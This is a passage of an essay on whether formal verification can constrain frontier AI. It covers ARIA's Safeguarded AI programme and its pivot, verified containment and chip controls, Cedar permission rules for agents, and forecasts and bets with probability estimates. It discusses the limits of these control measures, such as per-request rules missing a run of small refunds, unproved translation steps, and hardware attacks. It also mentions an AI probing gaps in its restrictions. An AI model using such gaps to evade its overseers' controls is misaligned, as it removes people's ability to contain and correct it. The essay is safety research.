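The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, set out to show that organisations would accept such a system. It committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI and appointed David Dalrymple, a lead author of the framework paper, to direct it. ARIA promised safety guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

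Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis, divided the work into three tracks:

1. The tools track would produce a language for world models and specifications, and a proof checker. Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI* lists up to £3.5 million for the first year of theory, to be shared among 10 to 16 awards.
2. The machine-learning track would adapt frontier models to build world models, search for proofs and train controllers that the tools could verify. ARIA planned to give £18 million, about 30% of the budget, to a single organisation.
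3. The applications track would use a gatekeeper in a real system, such as a power grid, a supply chain or a mobile-phone network.

Dalrymple wanted at least one demonstration in a narrow domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. The AI would have to beat existing operations on both performance and robustness. The larger purpose was to change expectations about AI with such guarantees. He estimated that people expected it to take 30 years to develop and to have only 3% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. If a successful programme changed those expectations to 13 years and 6%, he argued, it could become rational for competing countries and companies to agree to use powerful AI only with such guarantees.

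In November 2025, ARIA dropped the machine-learning track shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably gain the necessary skills without the programme's help. He thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have selected no team. This is encouraging for formal methods because a specialised effort to teach AI to write proofs had become less necessary.

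ARIA then cancelled the next round of applications in physical systems because of the speed of AI progress. The original plan allowed for the possibility that companies would not make the most dangerous AI openly available, but according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, that progress had proved the hypothesis false. The existing projects continued, including one that involved interviews with more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains.

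Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, succeeded Dalrymple as director and published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. It moves the £18 million to tools, makes cybersecurity the first application, and keeps the end date of late 2027. Ammann writes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient.

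By late 2026, a newer version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page invited teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks each result.

Under the new plan, the tools should also serve software, chips and scientific models, but the aim of constraining frontier AI is narrower. The aim in the first thesis was agreement that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper, while the aim in the second is to protect other systems from attack. One of Dalrymple's ideas for the new phase was a verified firewall for power grids and water systems, many of which now send data over the internet instead of dedicated wires. Such a firewall could stop an attack by an AI or a person, but it wouldn't restrict what an AI company may release.

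The narrower aim is probably easier to reach. A firewall has a clearer specification than a safe power grid, operators can add it to an existing network, and the seL4 helicopter trial is a precedent. ARIA has in effect moved from the second route to the third.

### Verified software and hardware around the model

Dougherty had come to a similar view, and gave up on proving an AI "correct" to focus on securing the infrastructure around it. Proofs don't close the specification gap, and attackers can also use side channels such as timing. Dougherty therefore describes proofs as one layer of defence among several, each with its own holes, and thinks earlier position papers did damage by suggesting otherwise. Omohundro would rather try to close the specification gap.

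This route could constrain frontier AI in three ways:

- **Containment:** A verified kernel could keep a model inside its part of a computer, as seL4 did with the attackers in the helicopter trial.
- **Theft:** Verified software could make it harder to steal a model's weights and run them without safeguards.
- **Control of chips:** Dalrymple and colleagues suggest AI hardware that provably works only in certain places, stops after a set time, or has a remote off switch.

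The third could also support agreements between companies or countries. Ammann gives the example of a proof that a computing cluster has stayed below an agreed amount of computation in a training run. The other parties could check the proof without seeing the model or the data. Dickson asks how they would know that the proof describes the machine in front of them. Ammann's answer is to combine proofs with cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, so the parties would also have to trust that hardware.

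One commenter on Ammann's post welcomed better software security but doubted that it amounts to a plan for AI safety. Another replied that no leading AI company was close to being able to stop a determined state from stealing its models, so any plan that depends on controlling a model also depends on computer security. Both have a point, because verified systems around a model can determine who has access to it and which channels it can use, but not whether what it sends is safe. A proof about a channel doesn't cover the content, so a chatbot on a perfectly secure server can still give a user dangerous advice.

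Of the four routes, this one probably gains the most from cheaper proofs, because the specifications are often fairly clear.

### Cedar and rules for agents

Formal rules can limit what passes through those channels. Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, powers two of the company's services, Verified Permissions and Verified Access, according to Torlak (2024). An application can submit an AI agent's requests to Cedar in the same way as a person's. These two invented rules apply to an agent that handles refunds:

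```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"billing",
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource
) when { context.amount <= 100 };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource
) when { resource.frozen };
```

The first rule lets the agent refund up to 100 pounds. The second forbids all refunds to frozen accounts. Amazon's engineers have proved that Cedar's design treats such rules as follows:

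- Cedar denies a request unless some rule permits it, so the agent can't refund 150 pounds.
- A "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule, so the agent can't refund even 50 pounds to a frozen account.
- The order of the rules makes no difference.

These guarantees cover one request at a time. Under the rules above, the agent could make ten refunds of 100 pounds to the same customer, unless the application keeps a running total and a rule refers to it. The application also has to check every refund with Cedar before making it, supply the correct amount and enforce its decision. If the agent has another way into the payment system, the rules don't apply there.

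Cedar also has a validator, which checks rules for errors before anyone uses them and needs a schema, a description of the application's data. According to Cedar's documentation, customers are responsible for a correct schema and Cedar's developers for a correct validator. The developers proved the validation algorithm correct in Lean. *How we built Cedar* reports that they found 4 bugs in the validator through proofs and another 21 in various parts of Cedar through testing. The tests also covered code that nobody had modelled in Lean, so the two figures don't show that testing is better than proof.

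Customers can also check a whole set of rules. Suppose a colleague later adds a rule that permits any refund to customers of more than ten years. An analysis tool that uses an SMT solver to search for a permitted refund above 100 pounds would find one. When such a search finds none, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, guarantees that none exists. That guarantee depends on translating the rules correctly for the solver, and translation mistakes are easy to miss. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) presents a framework for proving in Lean that such analyses are correct.

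### Automated reasoning checks for text

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks apply a similar method to the output of language models. They are part of Bedrock, its service for building AI applications. Suppose a company's handbook grants parental leave only to full-time staff with at least 12 months of service, and a chatbot tells a full-time employee of eight months that she is eligible:

1. The service translates the handbook into logical rules, which the company can review. Here the rule is that "eligible" requires "full-time" and "months ≥ 12".
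2. A language model translates the conversation into the same terms: full-time is true, months is 8, and eligible is true.
3. A solver compares the two and finds a contradiction, so the application can block or correct the answer.

The solver establishes only that the translated answer contradicts the translated rules. If the employee says she joined "last spring", the language model has to work out the number of months, and no proof covers that step. Translation can go wrong, as it did in FaithformBench, where the translation models silently corrected false statements. The check also can't detect that the handbook is out of date.

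Formal rules therefore suit an agent's actions better than its words. A rule can refer directly to the amount and account number in a refund request. A sentence must first be translated into formal terms, and that translation is unproved. For a rule such as "don't help anyone build a weapon", nobody has a formula that expresses it.

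## What forecasts does this history support?

Forecasts of how soon AI would write difficult proofs were about right, but verified software hasn't spread as rapidly as some supporters hoped. For frontier AI, the record supports a moderate chance of formally verified rules for what agents may do, and a small chance of proofs about the models themselves. The author estimates a 15–45% chance that a leading developer's agents will run under such rules by default by the end of 2030, and a 1–6% chance of a useful proof about a frontier model's weights by then.

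### PhD-level proofs within two years

In July 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD in about two years, which means mid-2026. "PhD level" has no agreed test, but AI was doing specialists' work by then:

- Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, written when Claude Code was new, describes an agent that could complete many complex proof steps but needed an expert as "project manager".
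- In February 2026, Claude wrote the lean-zip proofs with minimal guidance. Slides from the following month by de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, comment: "This was not expected to be possible yet."
- In May 2026, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, described proofs about production cryptographic code. Conventional tools translate the Rust code into Lean, libraries supply the mathematical definitions, and two AI provers, Aristotle and Aleph, prove the resulting statements.

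The capability forecast was therefore correct and roughly on time, and AI has since gone further. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026) puts the total length of these proofs at about 900 times that of the original seL4 proof.

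Goldhaber and Omohundro also suggested that in two years, an AI tool might turn a specification for controlling an industrial process into a verified program in an afternoon. There seems to be no public example of this. They concluded that researchers should prepare for future tools instead of building large systems with the tools of 2024. That advice has proved sound, and ARIA dropped its £18 million machine-learning track a year later for much the same reason.

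### Verified replacements from 2025

The same document sketches how verified technology could spread. Goldhaber and Omohundro called this "a potential positive scenario", so scoring it as a firm prediction would be unfair, but checking which parts happened is still useful.

| Scenario | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| In 2025, groups adapt Meta's Llama 4 to write verified software and hardware | General-purpose models and specialised provers can write verified software, mostly since 2026 |
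| Organisations feed in their existing code and get proved replacements | A few cases, mainly in cryptography |
| The world's software vulnerabilities rapidly disappear | No. Anthropic wrote in October that most software is full of bugs |
| Chipmakers generate provably secure chips for every function | No public example |
| AI chips run only models with provable constraints | No public example |

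The first row's forecast came true about a year late, and most of the rest has not happened. A commenter on the document had accepted that AI would automate the proofs, but predicted delays because programmers would have to change their habits and owners would have to upgrade old infrastructure. Omohundro replied that programmers only need to ask an AI for proofs, but suspected that big shifts would come only after AI-caused disasters.

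Anthropic's project also differed from the scenario in that Claude proved properties of existing libraries, so nobody had to switch to new software. Avoiding such a switch most clearly separated the earlier successes from the failures. The proofs are about the compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler. But they establish security properties, not full correctness, and they will become outdated unless someone repairs them when the libraries change.

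### Kleppmann's prediction

In *Prediction* (December 2025), the computer scientist Kleppmann forecast that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He gave three reasons: AI makes proofs much cheaper, AI-written code needs proofs so that people can skip reviewing it, and the precision of proofs makes up for the unreliability of language models. He thought fully automatic proof-writing might arrive "in the next few years" and that culture would then hold back adoption more than technology would.

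A year later, his forecast that proofs would become cheaper looks right, perhaps even cautious. He also expected specifications to become the hard part, and Tolmach and Klaus reported in September 2026 that they had. His second reason looks weaker because companies can also respond to AI-written code by testing it more, as StrongDM did.

The main prediction is still open. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* reports that the proofs for the SymCrypt cryptographic library cover new algorithms, especially those meant to resist quantum computers. Windows and Azure use the library, so the work could reach very many people. But cryptography was already the easiest field for verified software before AI wrote proofs.

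Kleppmann's prediction is almost impossible to score as wrong because its deadline is "the foreseeable future". We could call formal verification mainstream when a third of professional software projects use it. More than a third of chip design projects used it by 2022, 28 years after the Pentium bug. If software took as long, starting from 2025, it would reach a third in 2053, or in about 2039 at twice the speed.

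Kleppmann was too optimistic about one detail. He called it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past a proof checker, and seven months later Lean accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Two specialists who sign as Max and Thomas have since bet on whether something similar could fool people too. The terms are in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026). Max wins if all of this happens within a year of the post:

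- Someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that is wrong, either because it exploits a bug or because its statement is subtly mistaken.
- The proof passes Comparator, a tool that checks a submitted proof against a trusted statement.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it in Lean's online forum, and the flaw survives for at least 48 hours.

The bet resolves in 2027, and the loser will pay $256 to the winner's chosen charity. If Max wins, engineers will have a reason to trust AI-written proofs less, even those that several programs have accepted.

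### The lock bet

One project that Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Engineers would model the lock and the possible ways of picking it, then prove that none of them works. Hatfield-Dodds called this a "beautifully compact crux" for the whole approach, because the lock is small enough to hold in one hand but still requires a physical world model, a specification of picking and a proof.

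Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet up to $10,000 at odds of up to 10 to 1 that nobody would try, or that the lock would fail in design, in manufacture or by being picked. Omohundro declined, saying that the projects should happen, not that they would. Goldhaber accepted and put up $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2026, there is no formally verified design, or the proof doesn't rule out mechanical picking, or fewer than three matching locks exist | Hatfield-Dodds wins |
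| Three locks exist, and someone picks one by the end of 2027 | Hatfield-Dodds wins |
| Three locks exist, and credible experts try to pick them and fail by the end of 2027 | Goldhaber wins |
| It is unclear whether anyone made the locks, or no credible expert tries | Each side gives half its stake to charity |

The design must also allow at least a thousand different keys, with the lock secure against picking whichever key it is made for, and the people who try to pick it must see the design in advance. Goldhaber asked why one prototype wouldn't be enough. Hatfield-Dodds answered that someone might bend a part during a public challenge, and that a lock that can be made only once has little practical use. If the two disagree about the result, the team that runs the LessWrong forum decides by majority vote.

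If we ignore the charity outcome, Goldhaber breaks even when the probability p of winning satisfies 10,000 × p = 1,000 × (1 − p), so p = 1/11, or about 9%. Goldhaber later put the probability of winning below 10% because no relevant project had started in the previous six months, but did not concede, since AI might still speed up the work.

By early December 2026, neither side seems to have announced a result, and there is no public record of a verified design. Unless someone produces both the design and three locks by 31 December, Hatfield-Dodds wins without anyone having to try to pick a lock.

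The engineer Shane Wighton built an "unpickable" lock in 2026, but without a proof. According to *The Unpickable Lock* (Vedhathiri, 2026), turning the key moves the whole internal mechanism out of reach of any tool in the keyhole. Omohundro had recommended a similar principle, separating the part that reads the key from the part that checks it. Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026) reports that the lock was beaten. Its readers then argued about whether any lock could be unpickable if an attacker may use unlimited effort and equipment.

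The bettors faced the same question. One commenter asked whether a key-shaped device with adjustable teeth and pressure sensors would count as a pick. Even a device without sensors could try every key. Trying a thousand keys at ten seconds each takes less than three hours, so a lock with only the minimum number of keys could have a valid proof against picking and still be easy to open. Another commenter thought the bettors shouldn't settle the definition in advance, because finding a good one is much of the difficulty.

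The bet tests whether anyone will pay for and complete a verified physical design in a little over two years. It is a much weaker test of whether such a design is possible, because Hatfield-Dodds also wins if nobody tries. Hatfield-Dodds had been willing to discuss a bet that would count only if someone registered an attempt, which would have tested the method better. The bet also provides almost no evidence about software proofs, which don't need a model of metal parts. I therefore take the likely result as evidence of weak demand, much as with Tokeneer, and as only slight evidence against physical world models.

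### Three events that would count as constraint

People can disagree for years about whether formal methods "meaningfully constrain" frontier AI. Three events would be easier to check:

- **Verified permissions:** One of the five companies with the most capable models runs its main agent product under formally verified permission rules. They apply unless a customer turns them off, and the program that enforces them has a machine-checked proof.
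- **Required proof:** A regulator, or a standard that developers have to meet, requires a machine-checked proof for some part of a frontier system, such as the kernel that isolates it. A recommendation or an option doesn't count.
- **Proof about weights:** Researchers prove a useful property of a whole model's behaviour within a year of its release, while it is among the most capable. The property has to cover a wide range of inputs, not small changes to one prompt.

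NVIDIA has come closest to the first event with OpenShell, software that confines AI agents. NVIDIA says it denies access by default and enforces the rules outside the agent's process, where the model's output can't influence them. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) explains how a solver can check changes to an agent's permissions, and cites Amazon's proofs about cloud access rules as a precedent.

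Suppose a company forbids its agents to send customer data outside its network, and an agent asks for access to a new website. As with the refund rules, the solver searches for a request that the new rules allow but the company's limit forbids. If none exists, the software can approve the change without waiting for a person, which matters when long-running agents often ask for new permissions.

In *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, Raman (2026) writes that OpenShell is adopting Cedar, partly because a program can always decide how two Cedar policies compare. Raman also wants to add rules that depend on earlier events, which could stop the series of small refunds that ordinary Cedar rules let through. OpenShell's adoption of Cedar doesn't count as the first forecast event, because NVIDIA isn't one of the five leading model developers and OpenShell isn't the default for their agents.

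### From the old lags to probabilities

We can split each forecast into two parts:

P(use by year T) = P(ever taken up) × P(lag ≤ T − start year | taken up)

The record has too few lags to use directly, so we need a simple curve. Suppose that half of the techniques that industry will eventually adopt get there within the median lag m, half of the rest in the next m years, and so on. Then the chance of adoption within t years is:

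P(lag ≤ t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

The median lag for step 3, a first product, was six years. The curve gives 37% within four years and 65% within nine, and the actual figures were three of eight cases (38%) and five of eight (63%). Step 4, regulatory credit or default practice, has only three usable lags, with a median of 20 years.

On this curve, the chance of adoption in the next few years doesn't depend on how long people have already waited. So we can start counting at the end of 2026 for all three, which leaves four years until the end of 2030 and nine until the end of 2035.

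We can halve both medians to allow for AI. This is a rough guess, because the proofs' share of the work varies widely between projects such as seL4 and Amazon's authorisation component.

| Median lag | Adopted within 4 years | Adopted within 9 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years (record, first product) | 37% | 65% |
| 3 years (halved) | 60% | 88% |
| 20 years (record, credit or default practice) | 13% | 27% |
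| 10 years (halved) | 24% | 46% |

The chance that each event ever happens is harder to estimate. Seven of the 13 well-known cases reached a product, but only one of the seven pilot projects did. The ranges below are the author's judgement.

The estimated probability for **verified permissions** is 40–75%. The technique has clear rules, automatic proofs and an existing product, Cedar, and developers can add it without changing the model. However, a sandbox without proofs may be good enough for most customers. The event requires default use, but only by one company, so the historical lag to a first product seems the closer comparison.

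**The probability of required proof is 20–50%.** Regulators have mostly permitted or recommended proofs rather than required them, and the review of Sizewell B is a rare exception. The upper end is fairly high because the requirement could cover any component, including an already verified kernel or cryptographic library. The longer lag applies here.

**Proof about weights: 5–25%.** Nobody has a useful bound for a whole language model, even one the size of GPT-2 small. There is also little reason to fund such a proof, because if engineers can define a forbidden action precisely, they can usually block it far more cheaply with a rule outside the model. The upper end allows for AI finding new mathematics. The longer lag seems right here too, since chip verification took 24 years to go from Hunt's small processor to using proof as the main method for verifying a large component.

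For verified permissions by 2030, the old lags give 0.40 × 0.37 = 15% at the low end and 0.75 × 0.37 = 28% at the high end. With halved lags, the results are 0.40 × 0.60 = 24% and 0.75 × 0.60 = 45%. The same calculation gives the other figures:

| Author's estimates | 2030, old lags | 2030, halved lags | 2035, old lags | 2035, halved lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified permissions | 15–28% | 24–45% | 26–48% | 35–66% |
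| Required proof | 3–6% | 5–12% | 5–13% | 9–23% |
| Proof about weights | 1–3% | 1–6% | 1–7% | 2–12% |

These numbers are much less precise than they look, but they do show that faster proofs can have only a limited effect. Even if all lags fell to zero, the chance of a proof about weights would be no higher than the 5–25% chance that anyone ever produces one. AI would also have to raise that 5–25% chance, for example by finding a better way to bound transformers.

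### Is frontier AI like trains and compilers?

Most of the record comes from trains, aircraft, chips and systems software, and frontier AI differs from these in ways that could make the estimates too high or too low.

Developers replace their models every few months. This hardly affects permission rules, because the same rules can apply to the next model and each release gives developers another chance to add them. It makes a proof about weights less likely, because a proof that takes a year may describe a model nobody uses any more. It also makes a required proof less likely by 2030, since standards usually take years to write.

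Leading AI developers can spend far more than Praxis or the seL4 team could, and Anthropic has already produced proofs on a scale that no earlier project attempted. This raises the estimates for verified permissions and required proofs. Larger budgets help less with verifying weights, because the number of cases grows exponentially and soon becomes too large to check on any budget.

A train-control system mostly has to cope with faults and accidents, while an AI system also has to cope with attackers, and perhaps with the AI itself looking for gaps in its restrictions. This increases demand for proofs, which makes verified permissions more likely, but each proof gives less assurance because attackers can target its assumptions. Omohundro gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads memory in a pattern that flips bits in neighbouring rows. A proof that assumes memory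 keeps its contents doesn't cover this. One commenter argued that an attacker who controlled the order in which the hardware adds numbers could dangerously influence a model's behaviour. A proof about the model's weights would have to rule this out or assume that it doesn't happen.

Goldhaber and Omohundro expected a serious AI-powered attack to create sudden demand for secure infrastructure. This is plausible, since the Pentium bug had this effect inside Intel. Such an attack would mainly raise the chance of a required proof. But after an accident, governments may instead choose audits or limits on access, which they can introduce without a formal specification. Political pressure is therefore probably the largest source of uncertainty in the estimate for required proofs.

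Some early signs would justify changing these forecasts. If a leading developer offers verified permissions as an option by the end of 2027, the chance that they ever become a default should rise to perhaps 75–90%. If none does by the end of 2028, it should fall to 20–40%. For required proofs, the most useful sign is whether the final European cybersecurity standard for operating systems makes formal verification compulsory for any product or only accepts it as one kind of evidence. A useful bound on all 12 layers of GPT-2 small would justify roughly doubling the estimate for weights, even though that model is years out of date.
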